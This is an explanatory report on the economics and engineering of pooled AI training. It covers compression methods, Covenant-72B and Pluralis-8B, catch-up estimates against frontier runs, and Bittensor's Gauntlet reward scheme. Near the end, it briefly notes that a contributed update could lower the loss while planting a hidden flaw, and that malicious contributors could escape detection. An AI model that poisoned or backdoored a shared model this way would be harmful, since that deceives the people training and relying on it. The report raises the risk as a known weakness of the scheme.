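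Open-weight models and distillation can also spare a smaller developer much of the cost of training. A smaller developer can also catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute adds little on that task. Even then, a leader may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. A tiny advantage can also be worth a great deal in activities such as financial trading, where the aim is to beat others. Heim and Pilz's shorter account of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

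### Cheap capability and the price it can earn

The cost of using AI has been falling faster than these training costs for image recognition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

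The estimate covers the cost of running models, not training them, so it doesn't mean that a newcomer can build last year's best model for a thirteenth of the price. The rate of decline also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was about 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only threefold on another. Some of the decline could reflect companies selling at a loss, as Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article.

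Lower running costs can make scale more important. In the earlier example, the large developer had an average cost of 1.5 cents per use and the small one 11 cents. If the running cost c falls 13-fold and nothing else changes, the averages become about 0.6 and 10.1 cents. The ratio between them rises from about 7 to more than 17, because nearly all of the remaining cost is fixed.

The leaders benefit from the same technical progress as everyone else. OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one in Roodman and Bye's example. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) concludes that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier companies keep reducing the cost of a given level of performance while raising the highest level. The leaders can also profit from cheaper compute. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*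 (2026), cheaper compute always raises the AI model provider's profits and always benefits consumers, but it can reduce the profits of businesses that adapt the model for their own products, because they spend more on quality to compete with each other.

Falling prices may also enlarge the market. Zhang and Zhang argue that customers respond to cheaper AI by designing software that uses much more of it, such as agents that reason at length and call other tools. If use grows faster than the price falls, total spending rises, which by Sutton's logic gives the leading firms reason to spend even more on quality.

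A developer that reaches an old capability level is also too late to earn most of the money from it. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 66% a quarter, perhaps because the first companies to reach it can briefly charge a premium. After two quarters at that rate, the price is down by 88%. Cheap compute alone therefore spreads capability without closing the gap with the leaders, and a newcomer that matches last year's best model has to sell it at today's lower price. Its best chance is with customers who don't need anything better, since the leaders' extra spending gives them little advantage there.

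## How can many separate contributors train one model?

The main obstacle to pooled training is that internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center. Engineers have largely overcome this by making the machines exchange much less data. In 2026, two groups used such methods to train models with 8.6 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

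In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine keeps a full copy of the model. It computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every weight, from its share of each batch of training data. The machines average their gradients before updating their weights, so the copies stay identical.

The gradient is as large as the model itself. Take Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*, and suppose that each correction takes up 16 bits and each machine has a connection of 200 megabits a second. The usual averaging procedure moves about twice the size of the gradient over every machine's connection, because the machines first add up the pieces and then pass the averages round:

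time per step = 2 × 8.6 billion × 16 bits / 200 million bits per second ≈ 23 minutes

Training took 60,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last about 2.6 years. Links between servers in a data center carry tens of gigabytes a second. At 50 gigabytes a second, each exchange takes 0.7 seconds, and engineers can hide most of that delay by letting the chips compute while the data moves. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for DeepSeek v3, which is nearly 80 times larger. It assumed a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and got 5,000 years.

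Ordinary training is also designed for identical machines that stay switched on. Every step waits for the slowest machine, and if one drops out during an exchange, the whole job usually stops. Even in a data center, Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company can restart from a saved copy, but that doesn't work if a contributor leaves every few minutes.

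Forty volunteers trained a language model together before the recent wave of startups, in a run that Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues report in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021). Each machine gathered corrections to the model at its own pace until the group had processed a very large batch, so exchanges were rare and slow machines could do less of the work. From tests with several hundred volunteers, the researchers expected at least one person to have network trouble in most rounds. They therefore averaged the corrections in small groups that changed each round, so that a failure spoiled the result only for the machines in that group.

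### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each copy of the model train alone for many steps. The machines then average the changes in their weights, apply the result to a shared model and resume training from there. Epoch AI reports that the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example above, that would mean 120 exchanges instead of 60,000, and would cut their total time from 2.6 years to about 46 hours.

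The copies diverge as they train separately on different data, so their average is not quite the model that constant exchange would have produced. The resulting loss in performance grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight lowers performance about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to a factor of six at 10,000 copies, although nobody has tested anything close to that number.

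Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s. The machines trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates at 8 bits per number, so training was paused about 18% of the time. Later versions of DiLoCo send part of the model while the machine keeps training, which can avoid much of that delay.

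### Sending only the largest changes

Machines can also send less at each exchange. The method behind the 72-billion-parameter model is SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant, or peer, starts a round with the shared weights θ and trains alone for a number of steps, ending with its own weights θ_r. It then works out what to send:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

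sent_r = Q(Top-k(β × e_r + Δ_r))

new e_r = β × e_r + Δ_r − sent_r

new θ = θ − α × (average of sent_r over all peers)

Δ_r is the total change from the round. Top-k keeps only the largest entries, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The peer stores whatever it leaves out in e_r, shrinks it slightly by the factor β, and adds it to its changes in the next round. The last line moves the shared model by the average of what the peers sent, scaled by a step size α.

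The store prevents small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a weight changes by 2 in every round, a change has to reach about 5 to be among the largest, and β is 0.95, as it was for Covenant-72B. In the first round, the peer stores the change of 2 instead of sending it. In the second, it has 0.95 × 2 + 2 = 3.9, which is still too small. In the third, it has 0.95 × 3.9 + 2 ≈ 5.7 and sends the accumulated change.

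Covenant-72B's settings kept 64 out of every 4,096 entries. Each one needed 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. Compared with sending all the entries at 32 bits each, the saving is:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

The paper reports 146-fold compression compared with a 32-bit exchange, which would be 73-fold compared with a 16-bit one. The peers also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so each one uploaded about 4,400 times fewer bits than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step.

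The startup Nous Research uses a different method, DeMo, to choose what to send. DeMo converts the changes into a mixture of waves of different frequencies, as image compression does, and sends the strongest waves. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* puts the extra computing at under 1% of training time. Nous used DeMo for Consilience 40B, which it described in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed pre-training run up to then.

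Even with compression, download size limits how many peers can take part. In SparseLoCo, each peer downloads every other peer's update, so doubling the number of peers doubles each peer's download. Each peer also needs enough memory to train the entire model, so gaming computers can't be used for very large models.

### Splitting the layers between machines

A language model is a stack of layers. Pipeline parallelism splits these layers across machines, so no contributor needs room for the whole model. The first machine runs its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. After the last layer, the system compares the model's prediction with the real text and sends an error signal back through the same machines.

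When a model is split across machines, they still have to send each other a lot of data. Pluralis-8B processes text in sequences of 4,096 tokens and represents each token with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one sequence is about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send from each machine to the next over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

Pluralis Research reduced this about a hundredfold by changing the model. Each layer adds something to the description of a token, and the engineers designed the layers so that these additions can be written with about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. The sender transmits those numbers, and the receiver rebuilds the full description exactly. This design gives the model less freedom than an ordinary one of the same shape, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

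Several machines hold copies of the same layers, so those copies still have to agree. Pluralis had them average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, working through a different 5% each time, so that each weight came up once in 400 steps. The averaging ran in the background while the machines went on training. When an average came back, a machine applied it as a correction:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight it had sent)

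If a machine sent a weight of 1.00 and trained it to 1.03 while waiting for the others' average, which came back as 1.10, its new weight would be 1.13. This keeps the machine's own progress of 0.03 and adds the 0.10 difference between the others' average and the weight it sent.

Splitting a model across machines gets easier in one way as the model grows. If its layers become twice as wide, the traffic between machines doubles but the computing inside each machine quadruples, leaving more time to send each message. Avraham and colleagues conclude that larger models need less bandwidth for each unit of computing. But new contributors to a larger model have to download more before they can start, and if engineers divide the model into more pieces, every sequence makes more trips across the internet. Pluralis has tested the argument only on models of up to 8.6 billion parameters.

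A more radical approach sends no error signals between the pieces. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, each block of layers learns to recover the right answer from a copy with random noise added. Workers can therefore train their blocks separately and put them together afterwards. On Wikipedia text, a small model trained this way on one machine reached a prediction error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a run over the public internet, the error was still 1.81. In simulations of slow networks, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. These tests used tiny models, so it is too early to say whether the approach would work for one large enough to be useful.

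### Using distant machines for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training. A central group of computers sends out the latest weights. Distant machines use these weights to generate attempts at mathematics or programming problems and send back the text, which is tiny compared with a gradient. The central computers score each attempt against others at the same problem and adjust the weights to make better attempts more likely.

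Sending the weights to contributors is the slow part. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits a second. Contributors can keep generating attempts during the download if training allows attempts from a model that is a few updates behind, commonly two to five.

Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which combined attempts from more than 800 machines. The software discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model could learn nothing from them. This further increased the distant machines' share of the work, and they used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. But the run started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, so the contributors improved a model that somebody else had already paid to pre-train. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

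### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a much bigger test of pooled pre-training. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but each round used at most 20, and 17 on average. Anyone with suitable equipment could join without prior approval, and software scored each update to decide which ones to use.

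The peers alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchange, so they were computing for about 94.5% of the time. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a report from the team during the run, similarly put the overhead at 6%. It also mentioned trouble keeping the validator stable. The validator is the participant that checks the others' work and saves copies of the model for latecomers.

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on the finished model and several others, before any training for conversation. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B are models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers.

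| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Training tokens, trillions | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

This was a big improvement for pooled training. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU, and an early version of Consilience 40B scored 24.2, about what guessing would get on a four-option test. The results also show that such heavy compression does not ruin a model of this size.

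The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B is much weaker evidence that pooled training is as good as centralised training. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing data. Covenant-72B trained on newer, better-filtered web text and finished with a selection of instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues suspect that it lost on some tests because of differences in data and training recipes, not because of the pooled method. But those differences could also explain why it won on others, and better data might have offset some damage from the compression. To measure that damage, somebody would have to train the same model on the same data in one data center. Clark thought people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but found it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

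After further training for conversation, the model did better than K2's chat version at following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but worse on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0). Neither result is much evidence about pooling, because the team did this training outside the network.

Covenant-72B is also poor evidence about home computers. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips, so the participants were more like owners of small server clusters than hobbyists. Their connections may also have been faster than the paper states. It lists speeds of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but under its compression settings each update is about 16 gigabits. At those speeds, uploading one update would take more than two minutes, and downloading everyone else's would take about ten. The reported transfer time of 70 seconds fits much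 better if the speeds are in megabytes a second, which would make the connections eight times faster.

Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for, so it had to extend the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is a better test of training on ordinary hardware. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, a total of 330 contributed machines trained it on 500 billion tokens, using about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. Most of the machines had gaming or workstation graphics cards, and each had a connection of at least 200 megabits a second.

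Pluralis admitted about 60 of the 330 contributors at a time and replaced those who left. It divided the model into seven stages and ran the first and last itself, on 24 machines, because the last stage in particular required the most computation. It also kept four of its own machines in each of the five middle stages. The machines for the first and last stages alone provided about 30% of the computing capacity, so volunteers did a large part of the computation but depended on a stable set of machines that one company paid for.

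The system coped well with machines joining (669 times) and leaving (607 times). When many left together around step 40,000, the model's prediction error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. Each new machine spent its first 400 steps receiving averages without contributing to them, so that its outdated weights didn't set the others back. In separate tests on a model with about a billion parameters, training slowed noticeably only when fewer than roughly 85% of the machines completed their averaging rounds.

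Avraham and colleagues report that the run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised baseline, the training of Llama 3.1 8B on H100s. They measured efficiency as the number of tokens processed per second divided by the total advertised speed of the graphics cards. A pool like this one would therefore need about 1.6 times the baseline's total advertised speed to process the same text in the same time, which is a small penalty for home-grade connections.

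But the 63% figure doesn't measure cost or quality. Consumer cards and H100s differ in price and in the electricity they use for a given speed. The count also leaves out the 745 coordinating programs, which ran without graphics cards and passed data between the stages. And the model may learn less from each token, even if the system processes it quickly.

To assess how well the pooled run learned, Avraham and colleagues compared its prediction error with that of a run on a dedicated cluster. The pooled run's error was only slightly higher. Both runs used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, and the cluster run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm over those first 27,000 steps, but not how much the restrictions themselves affected learning.

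Faster connections wouldn't have helped much, since above the 200-megabit minimum, contributors with more bandwidth processed no more data than those with less. Contributors with the longest delays in reaching the network processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, partly because they also tended to have weaker cards. Compression reduces the amount of data but not the time a signal takes to travel, so distance may become a harder problem than bandwidth for this design.

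### Has anyone trained a larger model this way?

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest pooled pre-training run with a finished model and published test results, although 0G Labs (2026) disputes this. The company announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second connections, and that it was retraining it in public. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine which run was larger, because compute depends equally on the number of tokens. A run over slow links also counts as pooled only if the machines belong to different parties.

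Newer projects have mostly chosen cheaper hardware over larger models. In September 2026 the company Chutes announced an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090 gaming cards at a reported cost of $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). CrowdGPT, which trains a shared model on the spare capacity of people's gaming computers, attracted so many users that its servers crashed, as Gigazine's *世界初の無料・データセンター不要・100％オープンなAIを構築する「CrowdGPT」* reported. People clearly want to take part, but their interest doesn't show that these projects can produce a capable model.

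A larger open project didn't use pooling. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that would train on 18 trillion tokens, with public code and training logs. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so the planned compute is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times that of Covenant-72B. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute.

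## Could pooled computers match a frontier laboratory?

Pooled training probably won't match the largest frontier runs this decade. Even if it did, a pool would still not cover most of the work a leading laboratory does with its computers. Engineers have found ways around slow connections, so the harder problem is gathering enough machines.

### The catch-up calculation

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the largest pooled runs with xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known run at the time. The pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less. But they had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued:

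years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(pooled growth / frontier growth)

= ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI's own estimate is that pooled computers would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. The table shows how this time changes with the growth rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth at the frontier is four- to sixfold.

| Pooled growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
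|---|---|---|
| 20× | 4× | 4.3 |
| 20× | 5× | 5.0 |
| 20× | 6× | 5.7 |
| 10× | 5× | 10.0 |
| 7× | 5× | 20.5 |
| 5× | 5× | Never |

The uncertainty about the frontier hardly changes the wait, but halving the pooled growth rate doubles it. The 20-fold growth was likely to slow down. Epoch AI's figures imply that pooled projects started in 2020 from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single modern data-center chip can do in about 20 minutes. Multiplying a run of that size by 20 is much easier than multiplying one that already needs over a hundred expensive chips.

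### Where the runs stand now

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the best recent figure for a frontier run. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If these were Nvidia GB200s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed, the run used about 1.3 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 16-bit arithmetic, it would have used half as many.

Anthropic's models seem to have needed much less. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

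| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | 0.06× |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | 1× |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under about 200× |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000× |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 1.5 × 10²⁷ | About 3,000× |

The Astra figure could be too high. *My picture of the present in AI* used the same method, multiplying chips by time and speed, to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos, and that estimate now looks too high.

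A 200-fold gap would be easier to close than a 3,000-fold one, but matching a frontier laboratory would also take comparable algorithms. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A pool that spent 10²⁶ FLOP using only published methods would probably get a weaker model than Anthropic would with the same compute.

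Pooled runs have also stopped gaining on the frontier. Their compute grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or a little under fivefold a year. Covenant-72B was already training when Epoch AI published its analysis, and 20-fold growth from there would have produced a pooled run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by now, but none has appeared. Frontier growth may have slowed too, since Astra used only about three times as much compute as Grok 4 did some 14 months earlier. If both of these slower rates continued, pooled training would need about 13 years to catch up. But each rate is based on only two runs, too few to establish a trend, and Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 chips.

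### How large could a pool become?

Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate an upper limit. The first is Folding@home, whose volunteers let their computers simulate proteins for medical research. It reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2020, during the pandemic. Keeping that up for 100 days would give:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about the size of GPT-4's training run.

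The second is Bitcoin, whose "miners" earn coins by running specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses. The network made about 943 quintillion guesses a second, and one mining company put the cost of equipment at $30 million per quintillion guesses a second, which implies a total of about $28 billion. Mining machines can't train models, so Bitcoin only illustrates how much money a scattered network can attract. Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

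From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. Those durations look too long. At 20-fold a year, a pool would reach the lower limit in 1.3 years and the upper one in 2.8. Using the fourfold yearly gain on the frontier instead would give three to six years. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. In 2.8 years of fivefold annual growth, the frontier would advance almost 100-fold, so a pool with resources on Bitcoin's scale would still be nearly 20 times behind when it reached its upper limit.

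Advocates get a much higher limit by comparing electricity use. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis Research notes that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what he calculated for the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. *GPT@home*, from Gensyn, a startup building a network for pooled training, makes a similar comparison. But AI hardware costs far more per gigawatt than mining hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that ten gigawatts of AI data centers would cost about $90 billion for construction and $150 billion for servers. At that price, 17 gigawatts would cost about $410 billion, some 14 times the value of Bitcoin's equipment. AI companies have also grown since Long wrote, and OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

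The Folding@home limit, on the other hand, is probably too low, because it depends on the computers people had in 2020. About two million devices took part, so each contributed around 1.2 trillion operations a second. The machines that trained Pluralis-8B, including the company's own, averaged about 60 times as much. Two million machines like those could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, close to the estimate for Astra. Enough cards exist, since manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). But Pluralis had only about 60 contributors at a time, and a pool this size would need two million people with good cards to leave them running for over three months.

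### What a larger pool loses

A pool also gets less out of each operation as it grows. The sixfold loss that Epoch AI projects for 10,000 copies of a model comes from assuming that every eightfold increase in copies costs another factor of 1.5:

loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

With 64 copies, for example, the loss is 2.25-fold. A sixfold loss would add about 1.3 years to the catch-up time, even at the original growth rates. It would also reduce the Bitcoin-sized run to the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one data center, about what was used to train Grok 4. Better methods could reduce the loss.

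Compressing data can reduce the delay caused by slow links. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 chips spread over four regions, with connections of 60 to 350 megabits a second. Without compression, training was 13 times slower than in a single region. Compressing the traffic between the machines eliminated the difference. The researchers were testing speed on rented cloud machines, which are more reliable than volunteers' computers.

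Large companies can avoid most of these losses by laying their own cables. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The sites could exchange updates at every step, avoiding the loss that comes from training copies separately. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. It reports that the record for the largest campus has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

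### One training run is not a laboratory

Even a pool that matched Astra's training run would have matched only a small part of OpenAI's total compute use. Infobae puts the cost of the run at $500 million to $1 billion, which is 1–2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The run used the equivalent of roughly 270,000 H100s, about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, for only three or four months.

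The rest goes to experiments and to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and experiments probably took most of the other half. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers experiments essential before a long and expensive run because a mistake in the method would waste all of it. Grok 4 may show what happens without them. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' improvements in method.

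Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. At that rate, the site could do in about a day and a half what Folding@home at its peak could have done in 100 days. A company with such a site can test and discard many ideas before a pool finishes one run.

Pooled computers could close part of the gap with a frontier laboratory. Small experiments don't depend on each other, so volunteers could run thousands of them on separate machines with little communication. A pool can also copy methods that leading laboratories publish, or start from an open-weight model. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and finding out which requires large experiments.

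A pool also needs reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this stage adds abilities that the usual measure of pre-training doesn't capture. It is probably a smaller obstacle than the experiments because it is easier to spread across many machines.

People with idle older chips may be at a greater disadvantage in running a large model for customers than in training it, because new chips have improved much more at inference than at raw arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that one Nvidia GB300 can handle eight times as much agent work as an H200, a chip only a generation older.

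### Is idle hardware cheaper?

Long replies that a pool doesn't have to use its machines efficiently, because their owners have already bought them for something else. Home computers don't need the cooling that he estimates makes up about 40% of a data center's operating costs, and other contributors could set up next to cheap sources of power, such as landfill gas. Gensyn adds that consumer graphics cards often do more computation per dollar than data-center ones.

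One way to test this is to compare the cost of 10¹⁸ useful operations on a data-center chip and on a home computer. Infobae's estimate assumes $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for a data-center chip. A GB200 running at 30% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic does about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The home computer in this example has a gaming card that draws 450 watts and has an advertised speed of 165 trillion operations a second, roughly the specification of Nvidia's RTX 4090. Electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Avraham and colleagues processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of advertised capacity, which means about 22% of that capacity did useful work.

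| Hardware | Electricity per 10¹⁸ useful operations | Cost per 10¹⁸ useful operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rented data-center chip | 1.0 kWh, including cooling | $0.86–1.20 for everything |
| Gaming card, already paid for | 3.5 kWh | $0.59 for electricity alone |
| The same card with a sixfold loss from pooling | 21 kWh | $3.56 for electricity alone |

So the advocates have a point if the card is free, because using it then costs less than renting a data-center chip, even though it uses 3.5 times as much electricity. But the advantage is small. It disappears if the data center uses 8-bit arithmetic, which halves its cost, or if pooling wastes more than about 40% of the operations. It also shrinks as the card ages. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study that found the energy efficiency of leading AI systems improves about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a four-year-old card needs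 about three times as much electricity as a new system for the same work.

Long considers the price of training secondary, because a developer with the best available model can spread that price over a great many users. But to train the best model, a pool has to be larger than any company's cluster, and so far none has come close.

The largest pooled run, Covenant-72B, didn't rely on idle home computers either. Lidin and colleagues expected participants to bring data-center chips, which other AI developers would rent. Owners therefore lose rental income for every hour they give to the pool, even if they have already paid for the hardware.

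## Why would people contribute, and who ends up in control?

Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use the model for free. A participant who gave the training run weeks of time on expensive chips got the same model as someone who gave nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem. If nobody can stop non-contributors from using something, everyone has a reason to let others provide it.

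Suppose a thousand people could train a model together for $2,000 each, and a million people would each get $20 worth of use from it. The project would cost $2 million and produce $20 million in benefits, but each contributor would pay $2,000 and get back $20. Even someone who knew the run would fail without them would lose $1,980 by joining. Contributors therefore need another reason to take part, such as belief in the cause, payment or a share of the model.

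### Volunteers

People will donate a lot of compute to a cause they care about, as Folding@home's volunteers did during the pandemic, but Long notes that the surge was temporary. An AI project would need that kind of enthusiasm for months, and again for the next model.

Pluralis-8B had more would-be contributors than places. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators who, they write, saw the importance of the effort, although some may have hoped that the contribution scores on the project's public dashboard would be worth something one day. But only 612 different clients, counted by IP address, asked to join, and matching GPT-6 Astra's training run would take about two million.

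Many of these contributors were probably not hobbyists either. A gaming computer usually has 16 or 32 gigabytes of main memory. Pluralis required 80, and the median machine had 504, which suggests that a lot of the "consumer" cards were in servers.

### How Gauntlet pays for useful updates

The Covenant-72B project paid its participants through Bittensor, a network that issues a cryptocurrency called TAO to people who do AI work. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that the network consists of separate projects called subnets. Each subnet's owner sets its rules, "miners" do the work, and validators grade it.

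The grading system for Covenant-72B was Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In each round, a validator takes the shared model, tries out one contributor's update and measures how much the model's prediction error, or loss, falls:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

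Here θ is the shared model, Δ is the contributor's update, D is a random sample of training data and β sets the size of the trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the contributor scores 0.002. A harmful update raises the loss, so it gets a negative score.

A contributor's scores vary from round to round, even when the contributor does nothing differently. Validators also lack the time to test everyone, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run they compared only five contributors per round. Gauntlet therefore enters only the order of the scores into a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which can rank players who have never played each other.

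A lazy contributor could copy someone else's update and still score well. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of the data. An update should help more on the data its maker trained on than on random data, so the validator tests it on both and keeps a running average:

new μ = γ × μ + (1 − γ) × s

The value of s is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped less, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest contributor who passes nine comparisons out of ten ends up with a μ of around 0.8, while a copier passes about half and ends up near zero. Gauntlet multiplies μ by the rating to get the final score, so copying earns almost nothing. It also cuts μ by a quarter whenever a contributor fails a quick check, for example by sending an update late or working from an outdated copy of the model.

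Finally, Gauntlet divides the reward:

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity for all contributors

A contributor's earnings grow with the square of their score's distance above the lowest score, so someone twice as far above it earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that somebody with ten chips would combine them into one strong entry instead of registering ten weak ones.

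The payments seem to have worked as intended. For the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model learned faster than a conventional baseline, probably because contributors processed more data than the standard script required or tuned their settings. But Gauntlet pays only for updates that immediately lower the loss. It cannot reward people who find better data or test the model for dangerous behaviour, and an update that lowers the loss could also plant a hidden flaw. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious contributors could escape detection.

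### A contributor's sums

A hypothetical pool accepts gaming cards and pays each owner 0.4 TAO a month. The card draws 450 watts and runs all month, so electricity costs $55 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. If constant training wears out a $2,000 card in four years, that adds $42 a month. The payment and these costs are illustrative, but the first three prices in the table are real and come from The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

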